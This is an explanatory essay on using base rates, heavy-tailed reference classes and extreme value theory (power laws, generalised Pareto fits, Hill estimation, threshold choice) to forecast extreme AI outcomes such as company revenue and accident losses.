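# Using base rates from heavy-tailed reference classes to forecast extreme AI outcomes

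## Base rates, reference classes and heavy tails

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases, which form the reference class. If 30 of the last 100 bridges in a country cost more than planned, the base rate of an overrun is 30%, and someone who knows nothing else about the next bridge would start from that figure. Forecasters use the same method for AI. They look to past companies to estimate how much an AI company might earn, past disasters to estimate how much harm an AI accident might do, and economic history to estimate how much AI might speed up growth.

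Many of these reference classes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve, and a few members account for most of the total. A count of past cases is therefore a fair guide to ordinary cases but a poor guide to extreme ones, which are often the ones that matter.

### The outside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts how a failure of his own taught him the value of base rates. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the rest of the work would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken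 seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and the education ministry never used it.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's first guess the inside view because it came from the details of the project. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases and adjusts for what sets the new case apart. Kahneman regards the close match in this story as a fluke. He claims only that the method gives a roughly right forecast when the reference class is well chosen.

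Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for large building projects, called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, sets out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. In practice, the last step means moving the first guess toward the average of the class. Flyvbjerg concedes that a method built on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. This limitation is minor for road budgets but serious in a heavy-tailed class, where the next record can far exceed the last.

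### One case, many reference classes

Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs overran forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and the planner of a railway tunnel could defend using either number. A narrower class, such as undersea railway tunnels, would resemble the project more closely but might contain only a few cases.

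The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that each of the main interpretations of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, so treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid it.

Forecasters have no settled reference class for AI. The AI safety textbook chapter *Forecasting* lists several possible comparisons, including the industrial revolution, biological evolution and the spread of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, while some critics hold that advanced AI has no reference class. Flyvbjerg also notes that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

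### Thin tails and heavy tails

Human height has a thin tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. For American towns and cities, the ratio of largest to smallest population is at least 150,000. Wealth is distributed more like city size than height. In 2003 the richest American, Bill Gates, had $46 billion, about 77 times the $600 million that is the lower limit of Newman's model of large fortunes.

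Whether a quantity has thin or heavy tails often depends on whether the influences on it add or multiply. Height is roughly the sum of many small influences, which tend to cancel out. Firms and fortunes grow by percentages, so luck compounds. *Power Laws in Economics* (Gabaix, 2016) describes the standard model, in which all firms have the same average growth rate and the same random variation around it, whatever their size. Without further constraints, this process produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, and the spread keeps widening. If firms cannot shrink below some minimum size, the distribution settles into a power law.

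Under a power law, the chance that a case above a threshold u also exceeds some larger size x is

P(X > x) = (u / x)^α

where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. Some authors, Newman among them, state the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by one, so Newman's 1.80 for the intensity of wars corresponds to an α of 0.80.

Multiplying the size by ten divides the chance of exceeding it by 10^α. Three values of α give very different worlds:

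| Tail exponent α | Chance of exceeding 10 times the threshold | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold | Mean | Variance | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 times the threshold | finite | about 5% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 times the threshold | infinite | about 22% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 40 | infinite | infinite | nearly all, in a very large sample |

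All three have counterparts in real data. Gabaix reports an α of about 3 for daily stock market movements and typically about 1.5 for wealth, and cites an estimate of 1.059 for American firms, measured by number of employees. Newman reports an α of 0.8 for wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population.

Even the lightest of these tails is far heavier than a bell curve's. Gabaix calculates that with an α of 3, a movement of ten standard deviations is 125 times rarer than a movement of two. Under a bell curve, it would be about 10^22 times rarer.

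The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) give the general rule in *Forecasting*, a review of the field, that the average of X^p is finite only if α is greater than p. Any sample of wars has an average, but Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, this average is modest in most samples and enormous in a few, so one sample's average is no guide to the next. Real quantities have ceilings, which make their means finite. For example, no war can kill more people than are alive. But when the ceiling is far above anything on record, the mean depends heavily on events that nobody has yet observed.

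Heavy tails undermine the last step of Flyvbjerg's procedure, in which the forecaster moves the estimate toward the average of the class. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that cost overruns on IT projects follow a power law, and that for part of the tail the exponent is so low that neither the mean nor the variance exists. In that case, the forecaster has no average to move toward. The paper uses the term "regression to the tail" to mean that, given enough projects, an overrun worse than any before will occur.

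Heavy tails also make the reference class problem worse. Suppose company revenues above some threshold follow a power law with an α of 1.5. Of the companies above the threshold, 1 in 1,000 will exceed a hundred times it. Of those that have already passed ten times the threshold, 1 in 32 will. Both base rates are correct and apply to the same large company, but they differ by a factor of 32. The more specific class is better here because it takes into account how large the company already is, which a sceptic who quotes the rate for all companies leaves out.

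Not every heavy tail is a power law. In *Heavy tailed but not Zipf*, Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023) found that a lognormal distribution fits confidential census data on American firms better than the usual power law with an exponent near 1. A mixture of a lognormal and a different power law fits better still. The choice of distribution matters most where data are scarcest. Suppose a power law with an α of 1.5 and a lognormal with its median at the threshold both give events above the threshold a 1 in 32 chance of exceeding ten times the threshold. The chance of exceeding a hundred times the threshold is then 1 in 1,000 under the power law and about 1 in 58,000 under the lognormal. A forecaster whose records stop at ten times the threshold would have trouble telling the two distributions apart.

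### Crossing a threshold, size and average

"How bad could it be?" can mean at least three things: whether the loss will pass a given threshold, how large it will be if it does, and what the average loss is. For thin-tailed quantities the answers lie close together, so people can treat the three as one question without much error. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) shows how the answers diverge when the tail is heavy. Under a bell curve, the average of all values beyond a very high threshold is barely above the threshold, but under a power law with tail exponent α > 1 it is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, however high the threshold is.

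Two insurers might agree that an accident has a 5% chance of costing more than $1 billion but disagree about how large the losses beyond that point would be. If one believes that those losses follow a power law with an α of 3, and the other that α is 1.2, the average loss above the threshold is $1.5 billion for the first and $6 billion for the second. Losses above $1 billion therefore add $75 million to the first insurer's estimate of the accident's expected cost and $300 million to the second's. The two insurers would still get the same score in a contest that scored only their forecasts of whether the accident will cost more than $1 billion.

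The average is also a poor description of what usually happens. The second insurer estimates that half of the losses above $1 billion stay below about $1.8 billion, but rare, much larger losses raise the average to $6 billion. Taleb concludes that under heavy tails there is no "typical" disaster, so a forecast that "a disaster" will happen leaves out most of what a decision maker needs to know. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the word "war", which can cover 200 deaths or a million.

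They add that small errors in estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the estimated size of a loss. Suppose a planner wants to prepare for the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, but the probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten. The planner's figure for that loss will be off by a factor of about 2 if the tail exponent α is 3, and by a factor of about 18 if α is 0.8.

Petropoulos and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that quantities with an α of 2.5 or less are unpredictable in practice, because the sample average needs too many observations to become stable. Wealth, firm size and war all have an α below 2.5. The rule is a reason to doubt a shortcut in the textbook chapter *Forecasting*, which takes the average of three to five historical examples as a baseline. The shortcut may work for the time a technology takes to spread, if those times are thin-tailed, but it is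 unlikely to work for the damage the technology causes. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) object to single-number forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities in general, with the COVID-19 pandemic as their main example.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence community, has defended the value of yes-or-no probabilities against Taleb. His "superforecasters", the people with the best records, answered questions that could be settled soon, about events that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments never aimed to describe tails, and they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. But they argue that nobody can prepare for every conceivable catastrophe, and that choosing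 among them requires a judgment of probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. They suggest that a president who raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019 would have had reason to act differently.

The expected harm from events beyond a threshold is the probability of crossing it multiplied by the average size of the events that cross. For a tail of given shape, a tenfold change in the probability therefore changes the expected harm tenfold. Taleb and his co-authors went too far when they replied that skill at forecasting the crossing provides no information about that harm. Their argument does establish that the probability alone is not enough. The shape of the tail has to be estimated from other evidence, and a good record on yes-or-no questions is no evidence that a forecaster has it right.

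### The AI outcomes

A company's annual revenue is the simplest AI outcome that forecasters approach through base rates. It is an amount in dollars, and past companies supply the reference class. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses the example of a founder who promises to build "the next Google" to show how base rates create a burden of proof. There are vast numbers of startups and almost none end up like Google, so the founder has to show what makes this one different.

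Losses from an AI accident or attack can be measured in deaths or money. An insurer needs to know the average loss, and an emergency planner needs to know the likely size of a loss. People who worry about human extinction care about the chance that losses pass one very high threshold.

World output has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries. Karnofsky uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Years of economic history are an awkward reference class because they all come from one connected economy and each builds on the one before.

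Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky defines it more loosely as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." Neither definition specifies how large the change must be, which is also Taleb's complaint about the word "disaster," so two forecasters who give the same date may have different events in mind.

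Forecasts about transformative AI are usually about when it will arrive. An exponent estimated from fortunes or wars describes how large things get, and has no direct bearing on how long people must wait for an invention. Forecasting a date requires a reference class of waiting times or attempts. Karnofsky describes one such approach, which uses only the years and resources that people have put into AI so far and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. It builds on the old puzzle of how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. The classic answer, Laplace's rule of succession, treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the outset. The chance of still waiting after n attempts is then 1/(n + 1), which for large n is a power law with an α of 1. This waiting time also has a heavy tail, but the tail comes from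 ignorance of how hard the task is, not from the sizes of past inventions.

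## What extreme value theory says about the largest outcomes

A reference class contains few extreme cases and none larger than its own record, so forecasting extremes requires extrapolation. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and the tail of a distribution, which is the part above a high threshold. Its two main theorems show that tails take only a few basic shapes, almost regardless of what the rest of the distribution looks like. A forecaster can therefore use moderately large past cases to estimate the chance of much larger ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) points out that any such estimate needs assumptions, because there are no data beyond the largest past case.

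### The largest value in a sample

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes how M, the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution, varies from one sample to another when n is large. As n grows, M moves toward the distribution's upper limit, or grows without end if there is no limit. Comparing samples of different sizes therefore requires rescaling M, by subtracting a number that depends only on n and dividing by another such number. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families, called Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull. According to *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023), Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the families in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a rigorous proof in 1943. The theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem, which explains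 why averages so often follow a bell curve.

Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, a textbook, combine the three families in one formula, the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, ψ the scale and ξ (xi) the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/ψ)).

| Family | Shape ξ | Tail of the original distribution | Examples | Effect of ten times as many draws on the typical maximum |
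|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | positive | power law with α = 1/ξ | Pareto, Student's t | multiplies it by 10^ξ |
| Gumbel | zero | falls faster than any power law | normal, exponential, lognormal | for an exponential, adds a fixed amount |
| Weibull | negative | stops at a finite maximum | uniform, beta | moves it closer to the maximum |

The lognormal's tail is heavy, since it falls off more slowly than any exponential, but the lognormal is in the Gumbel family, like the normal distribution.

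### Values above a high threshold

A forecaster who keeps only the largest value from each year or sample throws away much of the evidence about the tail. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers every value above a high threshold u. For most distributions, the chance that a value already above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

and the approximation improves as u rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ depends on the threshold, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the formula for maxima. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ). When ξ is 1/α and σ is u/α, it reduces to (u/x)^α, the power law of the previous section. Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, proved the result for ξ of zero or more, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*,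 proved it for all three cases.

An earlier paper, de Haan's *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (1971), shows why so few shapes are possible. Consider a light bulb that has already burned for a very long time, and let S(x) be the chance that it lasts for at least a further x. Suppose that S has settled into a shape that no longer depends on the bulb's age, apart from a change of scale. A bulb that survives a further y is just an older bulb, so its remaining life must have the same shape, stretched by some factor A(y). Therefore

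S(y + x·A(y)) = S(y) · S(x)

Swapping x and y doesn't change the right-hand side, so it can't change the left-hand side either. Therefore y + x·A(y) = x + y·A(x), which holds for all x and y only if A(y) = 1 + cy for some constant c. If c is zero, S is exponential, and an old bulb is as likely as a new one to last any given additional time. If c is positive, S is a power law, and the longer the bulb has lasted, the longer it is likely to keep working. De Haan considered only distributions without an upper limit, for which c cannot be negative. If σ is the unit of measurement, c equals ξ.

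The same reasoning applies to sizes. In a class with a positive ξ, we can expect a company far past the threshold to eventually grow by more than one that has only just passed it. A ξ above 1 means an α below 1 and an infinite mean. Smith and Weissman consider such values unrealistic in most applications but not all. Newman's estimate for wars is in that range.

Pickands notes that the theorem's condition holds for all common continuous distributions. Smith and Weissman give an exception in which P(X > x) = 1/log x, a tail so heavy that squaring x only halves the chance of exceeding it. The theorem also tends not to apply to counts that follow standard distributions such as the Poisson, because counts take only whole-number values.

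A more common difficulty is that real data may be far from the limit the theorems describe. For draws from a bell curve, Smith and Weissman show that the error of the Gumbel formula shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so going from a thousand draws to a million halves it. For a lognormal, the best-fitting ξ is positive in any realistic sample and declines slowly toward zero. The lognormal that the previous section compared with a power law falls like a power law with an α of about 0.7 near the threshold, 2.3 at ten times the threshold, and 4.2 at a hundred times. A forecaster who fitted a power law at any of these points would overestimate the chance of values far beyond it.

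### Return levels

Engineers and insurers often express estimates of extremes as return levels. *New estimation methods for extremal bivariate return curves* (2021) defines the return level for a probability p as the value that a measurement exceeds with probability p, and the return period as 1/p. The "100-year flood" is thus the height that a given year's worst flood has a 1% chance of exceeding. If years are independent, 37% of centuries will have no flood above that height.

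If p_u is the chance of exceeding the threshold u, the generalised Pareto formula gives the return level for a smaller probability p:

x_p ≈ u + (σ/ξ)[(p_u/p)^ξ − 1]

The estimated size of the largest outcomes depends heavily on ξ. Smith and Weissman recount that the meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson fitted the formula for maxima to the highest flood of each year from 1843 to 1934 at Hartford, Connecticut. He estimated ξ at −0.26, the 100-year level at 29.0 feet, the 1,000-year level at 30.9 feet and the highest possible flood at 33.2 feet. If ξ were instead 0.67, which corresponds to an α of 1.5 and a tail as heavy as that of wealth but heavier than any river's, the same location and scale would give a 100-year level of about 127 feet and a 1,000-year level of about 536 feet.

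### Some member and this member

Suppose a reference class has 10,000 members above a threshold u, and their sizes follow a power law with an α of 1.5. Newman gives a quick way to estimate the size of the largest. Find the size that each member has a 1 in n chance of exceeding. On average, one of the n members will exceed it. Setting (u/x)^α equal to 1/n gives

x = u · n^(1/α)

For this class, the result is 10,000^(2/3), or about 460 times the threshold, which is also the return level for a probability of 1 in 10,000. The actual record has a 90% chance of falling between about 220 and 3,400 times the threshold. The same formula gives 22 times the threshold for an α of 3 and 100,000 times for an α of 0.8.

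The tail implies both a 63% chance that at least one member exceeds 460 times the threshold and a 0.01% chance that a given member does. Even a member that has already passed ten times the threshold has only a 1 in 316 chance of exceeding 460 times. A forecaster can therefore expect one of today's AI startups to become one of the largest companies in history, yet doubt that any particular startup will. The tiny base rate for each startup does not imply that none of them will.

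The power law also determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. A new member that breaks the record in this class has an even chance of being at least 59% larger than the previous record holder, and a 1 in 32 chance of being more than ten times as large.

The size of the record also depends on the number of attempts. Ten times as many attempts would multiply the typical record by 4.6 in this class, but would only add a fixed amount under an exponential tail. However, *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) proves that thin-tailed distributions can still generate exponential economic growth if the number of attempts grows combinatorially, as the number of possible recipes does when cooks gain new ingredients. So a record that rises by a steady percentage each year does not prove that the tail is heavy.

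### Where heavy tails come from

The theorems apply whatever produced the heavy tail, but knowing the cause helps a forecaster judge whether the tail will continue beyond the largest recorded outcome. One cause is random proportional growth with a minimum size, described in the previous section. According to *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017), David Champernowne in 1953 derived a power law for incomes from a model of how incomes change over time, and Gabaix in 1999 applied random growth with a minimum size to cities.

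The exponent α follows from the growth process. Suppose each firm's size is multiplied every year by a random factor A. For the distribution to stay the same, the share of firms above any large size x this year must equal the share that were above x/A last year, averaged over the possible values of A. A power law meets this condition when the average of A^α is 1. For example, if firms double in size with probability 1/4 and halve with probability 3/4, α is about 1.58. If they double with probability 1/3 and halve with probability 2/3, α is exactly 1, and a firm's expected growth is zero.

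Gabaix uses a related argument to explain why the exponents for cities and firms are so close to 1. An α of 1 or less would imply an infinite average size, which is impossible if a fixed population is divided among the cities. As the minimum size becomes very small, α falls to just above 1, the lowest value that a finite population allows.

Growth that stops at a random time also produces a power law. Newman describes a model by Reed and Hughes in which groups grow exponentially and have a constant chance of dying out. Their sizes at death follow a power law whose α is the death rate divided by the growth rate. With growth of 10% a year and a death rate of 15% a year, α is 1.5.

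For forecasts, the most important cause may be uncertainty about the growth rate itself. Taleb and colleagues consider a quantity that starts at X₀ and grows at a rate r for a time T, so that it ends at X = X₀·e^(rT). They state that if r follows an exponential distribution, X follows a power law. To see why, let m be the average of r, so that the chance that r exceeds any value s is e^(−s/m). The final size exceeds x only if r exceeds ln(x/X₀)/T. Therefore

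P(X > x) = exp(−ln(x/X₀)/(mT)) = (X₀/x)^(1/(mT))

This is a power law with α = 1/(mT). The tail gets heavier with a longer horizon T or a larger average growth rate m, which for an exponential distribution also means a larger variance. The table shows the effect of the horizon when the average growth rate is 10% a year, compounded continuously.

| Horizon | α | Median final size | Mean final size | Chance of growing more than a hundredfold |
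|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1.4 times the start | 2 times the start | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 years | 1 | 2 times the start | infinite | 1 in 100 |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 4 times the start | infinite | 1 in 10 |

Modest uncertainty about growth therefore produces very large uncertainty about size. The same formula can describe a class of companies with different growth rates. It can also describe one company whose growth rate the forecaster does not know, and the heavy tail then reflects the forecaster's ignorance.

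The power law is exact only if r can be arbitrarily high, which may be impossible. If r cannot exceed 100% a year, the mean after ten years is about 10 times the starting size, and if it cannot exceed 50%, the mean is about 5 times, so the mean depends mostly on the assumed ceiling. The chance of extreme growth also depends on the shape of r's distribution. If r follows a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, X is lognormal, and the chance of growing more than a hundredfold in ten years falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6,400.

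The result also holds only if a company's growth rate persists. If the company instead drew a new, independent rate from the same exponential distribution every year, good and bad years would offset one another, and α would be 10 at every horizon. A forecaster who extrapolates an AI company's growth over ten years therefore needs evidence about how long growth rates last as well as how high they go.

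### What the theorems assume

The calculations above assume that the members of the class are independent and that the process generating them is stable. For a power law, they also assume that sizes have no upper bound.

Suppose the 10,000 members fall into 100 equal groups, and all the members of a group have the same outcome. Each member still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 460 times the threshold, but the chance that at least one member does drops from 63% to 1%, and when one does, all 100 members of its group do. Copies of one AI model raise this problem because they share the same faults. Analysts can sometimes restore independence by merging related cases. Smith and Weissman describe 425 insurance claims by an oil company, some of which seemed to come from the same event. Merging those left 393 claims, and the largest made up 26% of the total cost.

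A small individual risk can also be misleading when the risks to different people are dependent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, John Ioannidis and co-authors compared the daily risk of death from the virus for people under 65 with the risk of dying while driving a certain distance. Taleb and colleagues object that car accidents are not contagious. Even when the two risks are equal for one person, a large rise in deaths is far more likely to come from an epidemic than from many separate car accidents.

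A return level that was correct for the past can be wrong for the future if the process changes. In Kelowna, British Columbia, the temperature reached 44.6°C on 30 June 2021, more than 5°C above the highest reading of any other year between 1984 and 2022. Calculating a return period from the earlier years alone would mean assuming that the climate had not changed. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that the historical frequency of pandemics is a poor guide now that people travel so much more.

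Smith and Weissman model the number of values above a threshold separately from their sizes, because either can change without the other. If values above the threshold become twice as frequent, the expected number above every higher level also doubles. A change in the tail exponent α has a larger effect at higher levels. If α falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the chance that one of these values exceeds ten times the threshold doubles, and the chance that it exceeds 460 times the threshold rises more than sixfold. The effect is therefore smallest near the threshold, where there are enough data to detect it.

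An extreme value can be evidence that the process generating the data has changed. In 1993, several Chinese runners broke women's world records by large margins, including one of more than 16 seconds in the 3,000 metres. Smith used earlier results to estimate the probability of so large a margin, given that the record was broken. His analysis strengthened the case that the performances were highly unusual, and direct evidence of illegal drug use became public many years later. For company revenues or war deaths, a record broken by a large margin would be much weaker evidence of such a change, because large jumps in the record are normal for heavy-tailed quantities.

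Upper bounds matter most in large classes. Suppose 10 million companies had revenues above $1 billion and followed a power law with an α of 1.5. The formula for the largest member would put its revenue at $46 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. The size of the market would make the tail fall faster than a power law long before revenues reached that level.

It is often impossible to tell from data on extremes whether an upper limit exists. Smith and Weissman show that the formula that best fits the maxima of samples from a bell curve has a finite upper limit, although the bell curve has none. Conversely, some distributions with a finite limit have maxima that approach the Gumbel shape, which has no limit. Statistical models of rainfall often have no maximum, while meteorologists calculate a "probable maximum precipitation" from the amount of moisture that the atmosphere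 can hold. Likewise, a forecaster who wants an upper limit for an AI company's revenue or an accident's death toll has to get it from knowledge of markets or populations rather than from a fitted tail.

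## How much data a tail estimate needs

Extreme value formulas assume the tail exponent α is known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the few large cases on record. A few dozen cases are enough for a rough estimate of α but often too few to forecast extremes, because a small error in α causes a large error in the estimated chance of a very large outcome.

### Estimating the tail exponent

Suppose k cases lie above a threshold u, and their sizes follow a power law. The chance that ln(X/u) exceeds s is then e^(−αs), so the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α. The forecaster can therefore average the logarithms of the observed sizes and invert the result:

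estimated α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator. It is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of any single case. For example, five accidents that cost 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 times the threshold give an α of about 1.07. If the largest had cost 100 times the threshold, the estimate would fall to 0.72, while the average cost would rise from 3.5 to 21.5 times the threshold.

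An older method plots a histogram on logarithmic axes and fits a straight line to it. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) compared this method with maximum likelihood on 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 1.5. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50. The straight-line fit gave 0.39 with a stated error of only 0.05, so the output would not have alerted the analyst to the mistake.

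The standard error of the Hill estimate is about α/√k, where k is the number of cases above the threshold, so the relative error is about 1/√k. The table shows the effect of this error when the estimated α is 1.5, which implies that a case above the threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold.

| Cases above the threshold | Standard error of α | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold if α is one standard error lower | Same chance if α is one standard error higher | Ratio of the two chances |
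|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 4,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 4 |
| 400 | 0.075 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 1,400 | 2 |

With 25 cases, the ratio is 4 at ten times the threshold and 63 at a thousand times the threshold. A range of one standard error on either side of the estimate excludes the true value about a third of the time.

Uncertainty about α raises the forecast as well as widening its range. A forecaster who thinks α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8 should average the chances that the two exponents imply, not the exponents. An α of 1.2 implies a chance of 1 in 250 and an α of 1.8 implies 1 in 4,000. Their average is about 1 in 470, almost all of it from the lower exponent, and is more than twice the 1 in 1,000 implied by the average exponent of 1.5.

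These errors assume that the tail is exactly a power law above the threshold. A more cautious forecaster could fit the generalised Pareto distribution, which also allows for thin tails and tails with an upper limit. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the large-sample standard errors of both methods for the shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for a power law. They are ξ/√k for the Hill estimator and (1 + ξ)/√k for the generalised Pareto. When α is 1.5, the second is 2.5 times the first, so the generalised Pareto needs about six times as many cases for the same precision. With 25 cases, one standard error either side of its estimate takes α from 1, where the mean is infinite, to 3, where the mean and variance are both finite.

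### Choosing the threshold

Most real quantities follow a power law only above some size, if at all. Setting the threshold for the fit too low lets in ordinary cases that distort the estimate of α, while setting it too high leaves too few cases. Clauset and colleagues simulated data that followed a power law only above 100. Their estimates were accurate with the threshold at 100, and the error grew quickly as the threshold fell below 100 but slowly as it rose above. It is therefore safer to set the threshold somewhat too high than too low.

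The threshold often excludes most of the data. Clauset and colleagues placed only 580 of 19,447 American cities and towns in the tail, and 59 of 211 large electrical blackouts in the United States. A forecaster with a database of thousands of entries may have only a few dozen that bear on the extremes.

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold. Some analysts plot the estimate of α against the threshold and look for a range where it is stable, which depends heavily on visual judgment. Others keep a fixed share of the data, such as the largest tenth. Belzile and Davison reject fixed shares because the theory requires the share to shrink as the sample grows. They also suggest keeping at least about 20 cases, whatever the sample size.

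The choice of threshold can affect one estimator more than another. Belzile and Davison used 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016, to estimate the rainfall that a given year has a 1% chance of exceeding. As they lowered the threshold and included more cases, the estimates based on the Hill estimator rose steadily, while those from the generalised Pareto distribution barely changed. The Hill estimator's smaller standard error is of little use if the tail is not a power law, and its formula always gives a positive ξ, even for data with a thin tail.

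Belzile and Davison add that analysts often ignore the uncertainty about the threshold once they have chosen one. To account for it, Clauset and colleagues suggest the bootstrap. They draw new samples at random from the original data, with replacement, and estimate both the threshold and α for each sample. The spread of the estimates measures the uncertainty in both. For the blackouts, they report an α of 1.3 with an error of 0.3, whereas the simple formula for 59 cases gives an error of 0.17.

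### Power law or lognormal

The Hill estimator returns an α even for data that do not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore combine estimation with two tests.

They first fit a power law above each possible threshold. For each fit, they calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed share of cases above a given size and the share that the power law predicts. They then choose the threshold with the smallest distance.

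They then check whether a power law is plausible. They simulate thousands of data sets from the fitted model, fit a new power law to each, and measure the gap between each set and its own fit. If no more than 10% of the simulated sets have a larger gap than the real data, they rule out the power law.

Clauset and colleagues compare a power law that passes the goodness-of-fit test with other distributions, such as the lognormal. For each alternative, they calculate the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed data are under the two fitted models. They favor one model only if the difference is larger than chance would readily produce, so in many cases the test is inconclusive.

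They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the plausibility test, including the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003, which Newman had earlier used as an example of a power law. The other 17 passed, but the comparison with the lognormal was mostly inconclusive. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files that a laboratory's computers downloaded from the web. Even with 3,455 papers in the tail, the test could not distinguish between the two distributions for citations to scientific papers. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, report the same difficulty with deaths from terrorism.

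A lognormal can be hard to distinguish from a power law in a small sample. On logarithmic axes, the density of a power law is a straight line and that of a lognormal is a parabola, but a short piece of a wide parabola looks straight. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of size, the slope of the lognormal's curve changes by 2.3/σ² for every tenfold increase in size. For a σ of 2, that is 0.58, which is easy to miss when only a few dozen cases cover the range.

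In one simulation, Clauset and colleagues used a lognormal of this kind, with a σ of 2 and a median of about 1.35 before values below 15 were excluded. For a very large sample from it, the Hill estimate of α would be about 1.03. The table compares the true chances with those from a power law with that exponent.

| Size | Chance under the lognormal | Chance under the fitted power law | Expected number in 100 cases, lognormal and power law |
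|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 1 in 12 | 1 in 11 | 8.1 and 9.4 |
| 100 times | 1 in 500 | 1 in 110 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 1,200 | almost none and 0.1 |

A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish an expected 8.1 cases from an expected 9.4, since chance alone moves the count by about three. Yet the forecasts differ by a factor of more than four at 100 times the threshold and about 60 at 1,000 times. In the simulations, samples of up to 100 from this lognormal typically passed the test for a power law. So did samples of that size from an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence for a power law.

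A failed test does not always rule out a power law either. *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) cites earlier work in which the procedure rejected a power law for simulated data that did follow one.

When the data cannot distinguish between candidate distributions, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking what process could have produced the sizes. Random growth, for example, would suggest a power law if there is a minimum size and a lognormal if not. Physical or economic limits would suggest a power law with a cut-off, which falls faster beyond some large size. This form fitted better than a pure power law for almost a dozen of the 24 data sets, including earthquakes and solar flares. Clauset and Woodard instead report a separate forecast for each plausible tail. For forecasts far beyond the record, this is more honest than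 giving a single number with a narrow margin of error, because the choice of model can matter more than the error in α.

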